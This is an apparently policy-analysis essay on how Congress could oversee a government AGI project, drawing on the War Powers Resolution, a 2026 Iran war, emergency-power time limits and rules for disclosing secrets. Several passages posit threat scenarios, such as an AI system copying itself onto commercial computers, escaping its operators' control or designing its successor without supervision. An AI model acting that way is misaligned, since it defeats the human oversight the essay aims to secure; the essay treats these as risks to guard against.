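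| Connection to weapons | Spending ban until Congress approves | Defence against an attack under way |
| Use at home against citizens | Ban in the statute | Exceptions only by a new law with a sunset |

An approval rule suits large training runs because they should be few and officials know about them early. Congress wouldn't have to vote on every run if each approval set a new ceiling, say four times the computing power of the largest run so far. The duty to notify Congress of new abilities would still have to cover dangerous models trained below that ceiling.

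AI research done by the system itself without supervision is the activity that most needs to be prohibited unless Congress approves it. If it were allowed until Congress objected, the system might design its successor before Congress could pass a disapproval and try to override a veto. The statute would have to define supervision precisely, perhaps by requiring a named person to approve each experiment that changes a model. Otherwise officials could call the research supervised when someone had only read a weekly summary. A six-month approval is long at the current pace of AI development, but a shorter one might leave members voting on the same question almost continuously.

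Requiring approval for every network connection would fill Congress's calendar with minor requests. A combined procedure sets a waiting period during which Congress can pass a resolution disapproving the connection, or one approving it and ending the wait early. This procedure suits only connections that engineers can cut, such as a link to one supplier's computer. General access to the internet should require Congress's approval first, because the President could veto a disapproval and it might be impossible to undo the connection afterwards.

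For weapons, the exception for an ongoing attack should cover only the systems needed to respond to that attack, and should require the President to tell Congress at once. A President might call an ordinary threat an attack, as administrations have declared emergencies to justify arms sales, so the statute should define an attack by an event such as damage to American forces or networks.

Domestic use requires the least flexibility. Since the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, Congress has forbidden the Army to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or a statute allows it, and it could take the same approach to an AGI. Officials who wanted the AGI to search citizens' messages or select people for arrest would then have to ask for a new public law. An approval resolution passed in secret wouldn't be enough, because the people whose rights were at stake couldn't challenge a permission they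 had never seen.

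## Time limits on emergency action and the record of the War Powers Resolution

An attack on the country's networks may leave no time for a vote, so any rule that requires Congress's approval needs an exception for emergencies. To keep that exception from becoming a permanent power, a statute can let the President act first but require the action to end after a fixed period unless Congress approves it. In Britain, for example, emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and a French state of emergency can't last more than twelve days without a new law.

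The main American example is the War Powers Resolution, which Congress enacted over President Nixon's veto in November 1973. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) sets out how it works:

1. Within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, the President must report to Congress. He must give his reasons, his legal authority and the expected scope and length of the operation.
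2. He must end the operation within 60 days of the date when the report arrived or was due, whichever is earlier. The exceptions are that Congress has declared war, authorized the operation, extended the deadline or been unable to meet because of an attack.
3. He may take another 30 days if he certifies that the troops' safety requires it while they withdraw.
4. Congress may order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution.

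*Chadha* put the concurrent resolution in doubt. Congress responded by creating a fast Senate procedure for a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

The Resolution states that it gives the President no new power to use force. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people still read the 60-day limit as permission to fight for that long for any reason. People could read a time limit on emergency powers over AI the same way unless the statute listed what the President may do before the limit expires.

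### Reports that rarely start the clock

Presidents have mostly obeyed the duty to report. Bridgeman (2020), in *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, counted 105 reports filed under the 48-hour requirement by the end of 2019 and classed 38 as describing actual or imminent hostilities. The rest covered other deployments, such as sending combat-equipped troops to guard an embassy, which require a report but don't start the 60-day clock.

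Presidents seldom state which kind of report they are sending. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019) counted 168 reports, including later updates, between 1975 and March 2017. Only one cited the section that triggers the time limit. That report concerned the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodia had seized in May 1975, and the fighting was over by the time President Ford sent the report.

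In 2011 President Obama kept bombing Libya beyond the deadline. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" because its mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. Lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon had disagreed, but Obama adopted Koh's view. That June the House refused to authorize the operation, by 295 votes to 123, but then also refused to restrict its funding, by 238 to 180.

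President Trump vetoed two war powers resolutions in his first term. In 2019 Congress voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, by 54 to 46 in the Senate and 247 to 175 in the House. The administration argued that refuelling aircraft and sharing intelligence were not hostilities. In 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Congress voted against further action in Iran, by 55 to 45 in the Senate and 227 to 186 in the House. The Senate failed to override either veto.

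The administration took the argument about hostilities further in 2025, when American forces began destroying boats near Venezuela that it said were carrying drugs. As the 60 days ran out, a Justice Department lawyer told Congress that the limit didn't apply because the crews could not endanger American forces. On that reading, the Resolution restrains the most one-sided attacks least. The Senate rejected a resolution on the boat strikes by 51 to 48 in October and one on Venezuela by 51 to 49 in November.

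### The war with Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump reported it on 2 March, so the 60-day limit expired on 1 May. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 7 April. According to CBS News' *Senate rejects Democrats' 6th Iran war powers resolution ahead of 60-day deadline*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on 30 April that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated".

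Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, explains why this was hard to defend. American ships had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April and had disabled an Iranian vessel with gunfire on 19 April. The Resolution also applies when fighting is imminent. Earlier Presidents who divided long conflicts into separate incidents, as Reagan did during clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988, sent Congress a new report each time. Trump had not done so, at least publicly.

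Trump restarted the bombing in July and sent Congress a new notice, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (2026). *Trump's Iran notice aims to reset war powers clock* (Ordoñez and Martínez, 2026) reported that he wanted to start a new 60-day clock. By 7 April, 36 of the original 60 days had passed. If the ceasefire had only paused the clock, the remaining 24 days would have run out on 31 July, counting from the restart on 7 July, whereas a new one ran until early September.

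The fighting outlasted that deadline too. In September, Vice President JD Vance said, "I wouldn't call it a war right now". The Los Angeles Times article *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026) lists his remark along with many substitutes for the word, including "excursion" and "skirmish".

Members forced vote after vote. The table gives the main ones, with votes to end the war first.

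| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Vote | Type of resolution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | 213–214 | Concurrent | Failed |
| 30 April | Senate | 47–50 | Joint | Failed |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Concurrent | Passed, after the House |
| 23 July | House | 214–208 | Concurrent | Passed |
| 23 July | Senate | 47–49 | Joint | Failed |
| September | House | 220–204 | Concurrent | Passed |
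| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | Concurrent | Failed |
| 19 November | Senate | 48–51 | Concurrent | Failed |

In June, for the first time, both chambers passed a concurrent resolution ordering a President to withdraw forces from hostilities. Under the War Powers Resolution as designed in 1973, this would have ended the war with Iran. The White House insisted that the War Powers Resolution was unconstitutional and not binding (Khaleej Times, *US Senate passes war powers resolution to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*, 2026). Trump ignored the vote (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*) and resumed the bombing two weeks later.

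A separate measure that would have gone to the President for signature failed soon after the June vote, when several Republicans changed sides. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* quotes Senator Thom Tillis, who backed the concurrent resolution in September but opposed November's because it was "just a statement from Congress". Some members may have supported the concurrent resolutions because they expected them to have no effect, so probably fewer senators would have voted for a law to stop the war than voted with the majority in June.

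### Why the deadline doesn't bind

A President can't legally delay the clock by failing to report, because it also starts on the day a report was due. But in practice, no one else has the authority to determine that day unless Congress passes a law. Congress has done so once, in 1983, after hostile fire had killed American marines in Lebanon. It declared that the clock had started and authorized the mission for another 18 months. Reagan signed the law but disputed that the clock had started.

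Congress also left "hostilities" undefined. The House committee that wrote the bill said in its report that the word covered confrontations in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. Because the law itself didn't include this definition, later administrations could adopt narrower ones, which they don't always publish. A speaker quoted in Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution* had to guess why the administration excluded the blockade from its definition, when the Supreme Court had treated blockades as acts of war in the 1860s.

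Judges have declined to settle these disputes. During the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, members of the House sued President Clinton for exceeding the 60-day limit, and an appeals court held that they lacked standing, the concrete personal injury that a plaintiff needs. Anderson thinks a future case could succeed. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that courts must decide whether a President has broken a statute, even in foreign affairs. A soldier facing deployment also has a stronger claim to injury than a legislator does. Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, disagrees, writing in Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* that courts have never enforced the Resolution "and they aren't going to start now". The record so far supports Goldsmith. A majority of one chamber might have standing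 where individual members don't, but its leaders have to agree to sue. Representative Gregory Meeks proposed in July that the House sue over Iran, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*, but Speaker Mike Johnson showed no interest in involving Congress further.

Meanwhile, Congress usually keeps funding military operations. Clinton's lawyers argued that an emergency appropriation for the Kosovo operation had authorized it to continue, although the Resolution forbids inferring authorization from a spending law that doesn't expressly grant it. Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026) reports a Pentagon estimate that the Iran war had cost $48.3 billion by 13 November 2026.

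A group of Democratic senators hoped to change this through the funding bill due by 11 December. Banner and Backbone's *Nine Senate Democrats Move to Defund the Iran War by Dec. 11* (2026) describes their amendment, which would bar Pentagon money for any use of force against Iran until Congress authorized it. The sponsors defined use of force as "any military operation or activity", including a blockade. They allowed four exceptions: defence against attack, intelligence work, non-operational support for allies, and evacuating Americans. Rainey's *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (2026) reports that the Republican leader, John Thune, said on 1 December that his party was considering the proposal. But an exception for defence is hard to write without letting a President call an attack defensive. Senator Peter Welch also warned that Trump could move other Pentagon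 money to the war.

### The case that the law still works

Defenders of the Resolution reply that Presidents behave differently because of it. Anderson calls the pattern "conspicuous compliance", in which an administration interprets the law loosely but also adjusts its operations to fit that interpretation. Trump had called the 60-day limit unconstitutional, yet on the day it expired he sent Congress a letter claiming to have met it. Within days his officials declared the original operation over and presented a new naval mission as separate, temporary and defensive.

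The deadline also changed some votes. Senator Susan Collins supported a resolution for the first time on 30 April and gave the approaching limit as her reason. Tillis said in July that Congress would have to authorize the war once a new 60-day period had passed. He voted against Trump in September, after that period had ended. The limit gives members of the President's party a reason to oppose him that doesn't require condemning the war.

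The War Powers Resolution's time limit may even influence decisions before a war starts. Government lawyers accept that a President needs Congress's approval for an operation big and long enough to count as "war". According to Brookings' *Using military force in Iran*, Christopher Fonzone, who led the Office of Legal Counsel under President Biden, said that the 60-to-90-day limit was the most concrete guide to how long an operation can last without that approval.

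This evidence shows more clearly that the Resolution affected reports, legal arguments and a few votes than that it affected the fighting. Trump ordered the April ceasefire more than three weeks before the deadline, and he had diplomatic and economic reasons to want one. Modest pressure of this kind would be useful in overseeing an AGI project, but it takes months to work, and a President who suspended a laboratory's safety rules might need only a few days to train or release a dangerous system.

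### A time limit for an AGI emergency

Suppose an AI system has copied itself onto commercial computers, or a foreign state is using stolen weights to attack American networks. The President might want to seize private computing centres to shut them down or to run a defensive system on them. He might also want to suspend the project's testing rules so that the defence is ready sooner. *Youngstown* suggests that he would need a statute for the seizure, which Congress could offer him in return for accepting a deadline.

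Reformers have already proposed repairs to the 1973 law. The National Security Powers Act, which Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced in 2021, would have defined hostilities, shortened the 60 days to 20 and cut off funds automatically. It never became law. An AGI statute could use similar methods:

1. In an AI emergency, the President may by written order take control of named computing centres, shut down or disconnect a named system, or suspend named safety rules. The order gives him no other power.
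2. An AI emergency is the theft of an advanced system's weights, the escape of such a system from its operators' control, or a serious attack that uses one. A rival's progress is not an emergency.
3. The clock starts when an owner receives an order or loses control of its computers, or when a system first runs without a required safeguard, whichever comes first. The owner, the special inspector general and each member of the safety board must report that moment to the designated members of Congress. A late report from the President changes nothing.
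4. The authority ends after ten days. An order that only keeps a system switched off lasts 30 days.
5. A pause doesn't stop the clock. For a year afterwards, the President needs Congress's approval before issuing another order about the same centres, system or threat.
6. A joint resolution of approval comes before both chambers automatically when the clock starts, and each must hold a recorded vote by the eighth day. Each approval names the powers it extends and lasts no more than 30 days.
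7. When the authority ends, so does permission to spend public or private money on the emergency action. Owners regain their computers, and the safety rules apply again. Officials may spend only what they need to hand over or shut down the systems safely.
8. Nobody may use a model trained or altered under suspended rules until it has passed the tests that the project skipped.
9. No other law, including an appropriation, counts as approval unless it cites this section and names the emergency.
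10. An owner, a contractor or either chamber may sue, in closed court if necessary, and the court must rule within five days.

Ten days is an illustrative figure, chosen because 60 days would be far too long for a system that can change within weeks. Item 8 deals with a problem that doesn't arise under the War Powers Resolution. A model trained under emergency authority still exists after that authority ends, whereas troops can come home. Surveillance law offers a partial precedent. It lets the Attorney General order emergency wiretaps for up to seven days without a court order, but if the court then refuses approval, the government generally can't use the information it collected as evidence.

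Automatic expiry could be dangerous. If the President shut down a company's runaway system and Congress then deadlocked, the company could lawfully turn it back on when the order expired. Item 4 therefore sets a longer period of 30 days. A President could abuse that period to cripple a company he disliked, but the harm from an unjustified shutdown is usually easier to repair than the harm from an unsafe restart, and the company could go to court immediately.

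### How the draft would handle the same evasions

If soldiers or officials seized a data centre, its owner would know and could record the time, and the ten days would run whether or not the White House sent a report. Suspended safety rules are much harder for outsiders to detect. Inside a government laboratory, establishing when the ten days began would depend on the inspector general, the safety board and the logs, and a President might dismiss the inspector general and the board members before changing the rules. The statute should therefore also require any engineer ordered to bypass a safeguard to send a copy of the order to the inspector general's office, where a deputy would receive it if the post was vacant.

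Renaming the action would achieve less than it has with Iran, because the deadline depends on who controls the computers and which safeguards are running. A President could call a seizure a "partnership" without affecting the deadline. He might instead avoid a seizure by pressing a company to rent him its computers, but renting them wouldn't suspend any safety rules, so Congress would still have to approve large training runs. He could also falsely claim an emergency. The definition in item 2 would help a court reject that claim, but only if the judge could see the evidence.

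The draft would make lawsuits easier when the government takes a company's data centre, because the company has an obvious injury, as the steel companies did in 1952. Even that case took 55 days from Truman's order to the Supreme Court's decision, which is why item 10 sets a deadline. No one has as clear an injury when the government suspends safety rules in its own laboratory, and judges may refuse to hear a suit brought by a chamber of Congress. Courts would therefore protect property better than they would protect the public from an unsafe system.

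Cutting off funding would matter less than it does in a war. Bombing Iran used up expensive munitions that Congress had to replace, whereas a seized data centre already has its chips and could run for weeks on little more than electricity. The statute should therefore add a technical limit. Access keys for the seized computers, and for any system running under suspended rules, could expire on the tenth day unless an official outside the project renewed them after seeing Congress's resolution. Engineers under orders could probably get around the keys, but they would have to break the law deliberately, and the attempt would leave evidence.

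Like any approval rule, the draft would let an opposition majority end a justified power for party reasons. The harder problem may be that a frightened Congress would approve powers too easily. Three days after the attacks of September 2001, the Senate voted 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1 to authorize force against those responsible. The law had no end date, and Presidents were still relying on it two decades later, against groups that didn't exist when Congress passed it. Members would probably approve the first extension of an AGI emergency just as readily, so the 30-day limit on each approval matters most at the second vote, when they have had time to read the evidence.

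## When legislators may tell the public about a secret project

A member of Congress who reads secret evidence and votes against extending an emergency power may be unable to tell voters why. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause offers some protection by providing that senators and representatives "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either house. Prosecutors therefore can't charge a member over words spoken in a debate or hearing, even if those words reveal a secret. But a member's own chamber can punish the disclosure, and the clause protects members much less outside Congress's proceedings.

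### Senator Gravel and the Pentagon Papers

The leading case began on the night of 29 June 1971, while court orders temporarily barred newspapers from printing more of the Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret history of the Vietnam War. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a meeting of the subcommittee on public buildings that he chaired, read aloud from the papers at length and placed all 47 volumes in the public record. The government objected that the meeting was unauthorised. Gravel replied that the cost of the war affected the money available for buildings, and the trial judge declined to look further into his reasons.

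Gravel reportedly also arranged for a private publisher, Beacon Press, to print the papers. A grand jury investigating their release summoned Leonard Rodberg, an aide Gravel had hired on the day of the meeting. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gravel v. United States* (1972), Justice Byron White called Gravel's immunity for the meeting itself "incontrovertible". Rodberg shared that immunity for any help that would have been a protected legislative act if Gravel had done it himself. The arrangement with Beacon Press was not protected, because it was not part of the Senate's work. The grand jury could also ask Rodberg where the papers had come from, as long as its questions didn't touch on legislative acts.

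Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, a senator could read the results of a failed AI safety test aloud at a hearing without risking prison. The engineer who gave her the document could still face charges, and a grand jury might question her aide to find out who the engineer was. She would have less protection if she gave the results to reporters outside the hearing. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a defamation case, the Supreme Court held that the clause doesn't cover a senator's press releases and newsletters.

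The *Gravel* opinion left open what happens when a whole chamber orders publication. A year later, in *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), the Court held that members were immune for voting to publish a report that named schoolchildren, but that the officials who distributed it to the public might not be. A committee that wanted to publish a secret report on an AGI would therefore have reason to protect the officials who print and distribute it as well as its members.

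Reading a long document into the record can also take hours, though a single page about an AI system's escape would take about two minutes. In 2014 Gravel urged Senator Mark Udall to read out the Intelligence Committee's report on CIA interrogations. He warned that if any senator objected to simply inserting the document, Udall would have to "read the whole thing", according to The Intercept (2014). At two minutes a page, the 480-page summary would have taken 16 hours.

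### Punishment by a member's own chamber

Each house of the U.S. Congress may punish its members and, by a two-thirds vote, expel them. The *Rules of the House of Representatives* require the ethics committee to investigate unauthorised disclosures of intelligence. It can recommend censure, removal from a committee or expulsion. The Senate has similar rules.

The Senate censured Timothy Pickering in 1811 for reading secret documents aloud in open session, and Benjamin Tappan in 1844 for giving a secret treaty to a newspaper. Members have fared better since. In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been on the CIA's payroll, and the House did not punish him. Members may be more likely to lose access to secrets than to be formally punished. Senator Patrick Leahy gave up his seat on the Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting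 a reporter see a draft report on the Iran-Contra affair, although the draft was unclassified.

### The formal route

A member who doesn't want to act alone can ask the Intelligence Committee to publish. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate committee in 1976, sets out the procedure. Just Security's *State of play of the SSCI report on the CIA interrogation program* reproduces the text, which works as follows:

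1. Any member of the committee may request a vote on publishing a piece of information. The committee must meet to vote within five days.
2. If the committee votes to publish something that the executive supplied and wants kept secret, it consults the Senate's two party leaders and then notifies the President.
3. The President has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If he doesn't object, the committee may publish.
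4. If he does object, the committee or the two party leaders jointly may send the question to the full Senate.
5. The Senate takes up the question in closed session on the fourth session day after it receives the committee's report, and votes by the ninth. The vote is public but doesn't reveal the information. Senators can order publication, forbid it or leave the final decision to the committee.

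Step 4 is the weak point. According to Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), nobody has to send the dispute to the Senate, and no deadline applies. A President's objection therefore succeeds if the committee backs down.

The House procedure is nearly the same, but the committee doesn't have to consult party leaders, and only the committee can send a dispute to the floor. If its chair then doesn't ask for a closed session within four session days, any member may. The House debates for up to two hours and votes in public. In 1980 the Speaker pro tempore ruled that the restrictions bind only the committee, so the House itself may release anything properly presented to it in secret session, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

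These procedures apply to the intelligence committees. If the Armed Services committees or a new joint committee oversaw a secret AGI project, they would have no equivalent five-day limit on the President unless Congress wrote one.

The executive branch has never clearly accepted Congress's power to publish. In 2014 a CIA official told a court that the Senate committee would have to submit its interrogation report for declassification review before releasing it. The committee maintained that control of the report lay "exclusively" with it. Just Security had trouble identifying a legal basis for the executive's view, because no criminal statute generally forbids publishing this sort of classified information and the President's order on classification mainly directs his own officials. The clearest limit was the committee's own rule requiring it to follow section 8.

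### Publishing over a President's objection

Congress had its first major disputes over publication before these procedures existed. In November 1975 President Ford objected to a report by Senator Church's committee on CIA assassination plots. The Senate discussed it in closed session and adjourned without voting, and the committee published it that day. The House, however, voted 246 to 124 on 29 January 1976 to block the report of Representative Pike's committee until the President certified that it wouldn't harm intelligence work. Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, gave a leaked copy to the *Village Voice*, which printed much of it. The House ethics committee investigated but never identified Schorr's source.

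The Senate committee's longest fight over publication was about its interrogation report, which came from the same investigation in which CIA officers had searched its files. On 3 April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to send the summary to President Obama for declassification, without using section 8. Its chair, Dianne Feinstein, hoped he would finish within 30 days. In August she rejected his administration's redactions, which she said would "eliminate or obscure key facts", the Federation of American Scientists reported. One dispute was over the pseudonyms the committee had already given CIA officers, which the administration wanted to black out too.

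Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member, threatened to use section 8, according to Common Dreams (2014). The committee published the summary on 9 December, 250 days after its vote. In her floor statement that day, Feinstein said the full 6,700-page report remained classified. A journalist sued for the full report in 2021, but the courts refused to order its release.

Point of Order's *SSCI's Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate's Prerogatives* (2014) criticised Feinstein for never requesting a vote under section 8. A formal notice would have given Obama five days to object personally to each disputed passage, whereas negotiation let his officials argue for months. But Feinstein had reason to be cautious, because a compromise kept the agencies' cooperation and the Senate might have voted against her.

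### A power for the majority

In 2018 the House Intelligence Committee used its procedure for the first time in more than 40 years, WSVN reported. Its Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, had a memo alleging that the FBI had misled a court so that it could surveil a former Trump campaign adviser. On 29 January the committee voted on party lines to publish the memo, according to Adam Schiff, its senior Democrat. The committee's *Rep. Schiff Availability After Vote to Release Nunes Memo* (2018) records that the majority blocked publication of the Democrats' reply at the same meeting. A House resolution later accused Nunes of sending the White House a version of the memo with material changes that the committee hadn't approved.

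President Trump declassified the Republican memo on 2 February. Three days later the committee voted unanimously to release the Democrats' memo (Randall, 2018, *House Committee Votes to Release Democrats’ Memo on FISA Application*). Trump's counsel, Don McGahn, sent it back for changes, although Point of Order argued that the committee didn't need McGahn's permission. The public saw a redacted version on 24 February, 22 days after the Republican one.

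Here the majority used the power to help a President, who had little reason to object. A majority that supported an AGI project could likewise publish the project's successful tests and keep its failures secret. The House rule was also vague. Point of Order's *Marking Time on the Nunes Memo (with update)* (2018) couldn't establish whether Saturday counted towards the President's five days, or who could release the memo once they had passed.

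It is harder for a minority of legislators to tell the public about a secret project. In May 2011, during a debate on surveillance law, Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that when Americans learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He couldn't say publicly that the government was using the law to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. The public learned this two years later from Edward Snowden. In 2015 an appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

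Wyden's warning was accurate but too vague for voters to act on. Common Dreams (2013), citing the news service McClatchy, noted that the Senate committee could have voted to disclose the surveillance programme all along. Wyden could have forced a vote within five days, but he would almost certainly have lost because most of his colleagues supported the surveillance. He could also have read the facts on the Senate floor, where the Speech or Debate Clause would have protected him from prosecution, but he would have risked his seat on the committee and his access to further secrets.

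### Britain's Prime Minister has the last word

British legislators have less power to publish. The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament, whom the Prime Minister nominates and Parliament appoints. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee must send each report to the Prime Minister before publication. After consulting the committee, the Prime Minister can require it to remove anything he or she decides would harm the intelligence agencies' work. The committee can't appeal to Parliament, but it must tell readers when it has left something out, and it marks the gaps with asterisks.

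The Act sets no deadline for the Prime Minister to clear a report. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019, and he didn't clear it until the day after the December general election. Parliament then had to form a new committee, which released the report on 21 July 2020, about nine months after Johnson received it. Under the American procedure, the old committee could have published the report before the election if Johnson had said nothing for five days. The British practice of marking every omission is still worth copying, because readers of an AGI report would at least know where to ask questions.

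### Why committees rarely use the power

Using section 8 could start a public conflict, and Just Security pointed out that this would probably make the executive more reluctant to share secrets beyond what the law requires. Members also fear blame if somebody dies after a disclosure. Even Feinstein said, on the day the interrogation report was published, that she had considered delaying it because of turmoil abroad. The procedure can also be too slow. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2006), a senator who wanted to declassify parts of an Intelligence Committee report asked for a floor vote instead, because the section 8 process would not finish before the Senate adjourned.

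The power to disclose can give a committee leverage even without a final Senate vote, because a President who expects to lose that vote has a reason to settle. Point of Order identifies three ways a dispute can end after the committee votes but before the Senate decides it. Party leaders may negotiate a settlement, the President may drop some or all of his objection, or the committee and leaders may choose not to send the dispute to the floor.

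There is only modest evidence that threatening to disclose secrets gives legislators leverage. Obama had publicly promised to declassify the interrogation findings before Wyden's threat could have had much effect on the final text, and the published summary still hid most CIA officers' pseudonyms. Legislators also need enough votes to carry out the threat. Feinstein had a majority of her committee in 2014, but Wyden had no comparable support in 2011. A captured committee would gain no leverage from the power to disclose, because everyone would know the committee wouldn't use it.

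### Which facts about an AGI should be public

Congress could avoid some of these fights by deciding in advance which facts need to stay secret, since some disclosures would do much more harm than others. A rival could use a training method to build its own AGI, but could do little with the name of the official who is allowed to give the system orders.

| Fact | What disclosure could cost | Who needs to know | Default |
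|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and host agency | A rival speeds up or attempts sabotage | Voters, courts and all of Congress | Public from the start |
| Total budget | A rough guide to the project's size | Taxpayers and all of Congress | Public every year |
| Chain of command and legal authority | Spies learn whom to target | Anyone the system might be used against | Public |
| Thresholds crossed | A rival learns how close the project is to success | Voters, allies and affected industries | Public after a delay |
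| Serious incidents | An attacker exploits a weakness before engineers fix it | People and companies in danger | Prompt warning, details later |
| Technical methods | A rival copies the system or defeats its safeguards | Cleared staff and designated members | Secret |

The project's existence is the most disputed item because disclosing any other fact about the project would reveal it. Advocates of executive control fear that an announcement would start a race or provoke an attack. That risk could be real, but a project that employs thousands of people and uses as much electricity as a city would be hard to hide from a foreign intelligence service, though perhaps easier to hide from voters. The government kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, officially secret from 1961 until 1992, long after newspapers had written about it. Secrecy would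 be most justified for a short time at the start, while officials secured the site.

Publishing the project's total budget has a good precedent. A 2007 law requires the director of national intelligence to publish the yearly total for the main intelligence programme, but not the details. The first figure was $43.5 billion. An AGI budget would reveal more because it covers a single project, so Congress could publish it as a wide range, such as $10 billion to $20 billion.

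The case for disclosure is strongest for the chain of command. Americans know that the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and knowing this doesn't help an enemy obtain the codes. They should also know which offices can direct an AGI and under what law. Wyden's experience is a reason to disclose the government's interpretations of that law too. Since 2015, the government has had to review the surveillance court's significant opinions for release and publish at least a summary.

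Deciding what to tell the public about capability thresholds is harder. If the government always announced a crossing at once, a rival could treat silence as proof that the project hadn't succeeded. Delayed statements on fixed dates would reveal less. They should cover only confirmed crossings, because many first notices to Congress would be false alarms. They should also name only the type of ability, such as automated AI research, and leave out the score and the test.

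Incidents that endanger outsiders need to be handled faster. If a runaway system has entered a company's computers, the company can't repair them while the warning is classified. It needs to know which systems are affected and what to disconnect, but not how the AI was trained.

### A rule for publication by default

A statute and matching rules in each chamber could put these defaults into effect:

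1. Within 90 days of the project's start, the President publishes its existence, its host agency, its legal authority and the offices that can direct the system. Each year he publishes a budget band that includes private contributions.
2. The government publishes any legal opinion on using the system within the United States, with operational details removed.
3. On a fixed date every three months, the project publishes the number of notices it has sent Congress. It also names each type of ability confirmed more than 90 days earlier.
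4. If an incident endangers people or computers outside the project, officials warn those at risk within 72 hours of discovering it. They publish a general account within 30 days.
5. The President may postpone a publication under item 3 once, for 90 days, and a general account under item 4 once, for 30 days. He must personally sign the reasons and send them to the designated members of Congress. A longer delay needs a new law.
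6. Weights, training methods, security arrangements and detailed test records stay secret unless a full chamber votes to release them.
7. Any designated member may force a committee vote on publishing more within five calendar days. If the President objects to a release that the committee has approved, the question goes to the full chamber automatically.
8. Each release includes a statement from the minority and marks every omission. Nobody may change the text after the vote.
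9. A member may say publicly that they have requested a vote and how the committee voted, without revealing the subject.

Under item 3, the public would learn of a confirmed ability about three to six months later, or up to nine months if the President postponed publication. That is too slow to stop a dangerous step, so Congress would still need its 48-hour notice. But voters would usually learn of a major change before the next election.

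A statute can require officials to publish by a deadline, but under *Chadha* it can't let a committee order them to publish something else. The committee can instead release its own copy, which is why items 7 to 9 belong in chamber rules. The House could adopt those items by majority vote in January 2027. In the Senate, opponents could delay a resolution unless 60 senators voted to end debate.

The rule should also cover Congress's own records. According to the Federation of American Scientists, no classified annex to an intelligence authorization bill had been declassified as of 2014, because such records stay secret until a committee asks for a review. If Congress approved an AGI's training or use in an annex, citizens might never learn what their representatives allowed. The rule could require the committees to review each annex after two years and publish whatever no longer needed protection,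 including how members voted.

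## How fast each design could respond to the same event

Publication months later can inform voters but comes too late to stop a dangerous step. Congress would have to act within days or weeks to do that, and a common objection to every form of oversight is that legislatures are too slow. Congress has passed some major laws within two weeks and taken most of a year over others.

### How long Congress has taken

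The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House gave congressional leaders a draft resolution authorizing military force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007), leaders of both parties negotiated the text and bypassed the committees. The Senate passed it before 11 a.m. on 14 September, and the House passed it late that evening after several hours of debate. President Bush signed it on 18 September, six days after the first draft.

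The 2008 bank rescue took 13 days to become law. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell sharply. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October. The House passed it on 3 October, and Bush signed it the same day.

Congress took far longer to pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Supporters of a strong military role introduced the first bill on 3 October 1945, less than two months after Hiroshima. Many atomic scientists opposed it, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that favoured civilian control. President Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, 302 days after the first bill was introduced, and the commission it created took over the bomb programme the following January.

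The AI package of 2026 has also moved slowly. The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June ran to 269 pages, while the U.S. Congress' *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) fills two printed pages. The draft covered subjects from cybersecurity to teacher training, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, Saxena reported. The sponsors split it into 11 bills. Three weeks after the draft appeared, the House Science Committee approved one that would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But by 17 September none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December.

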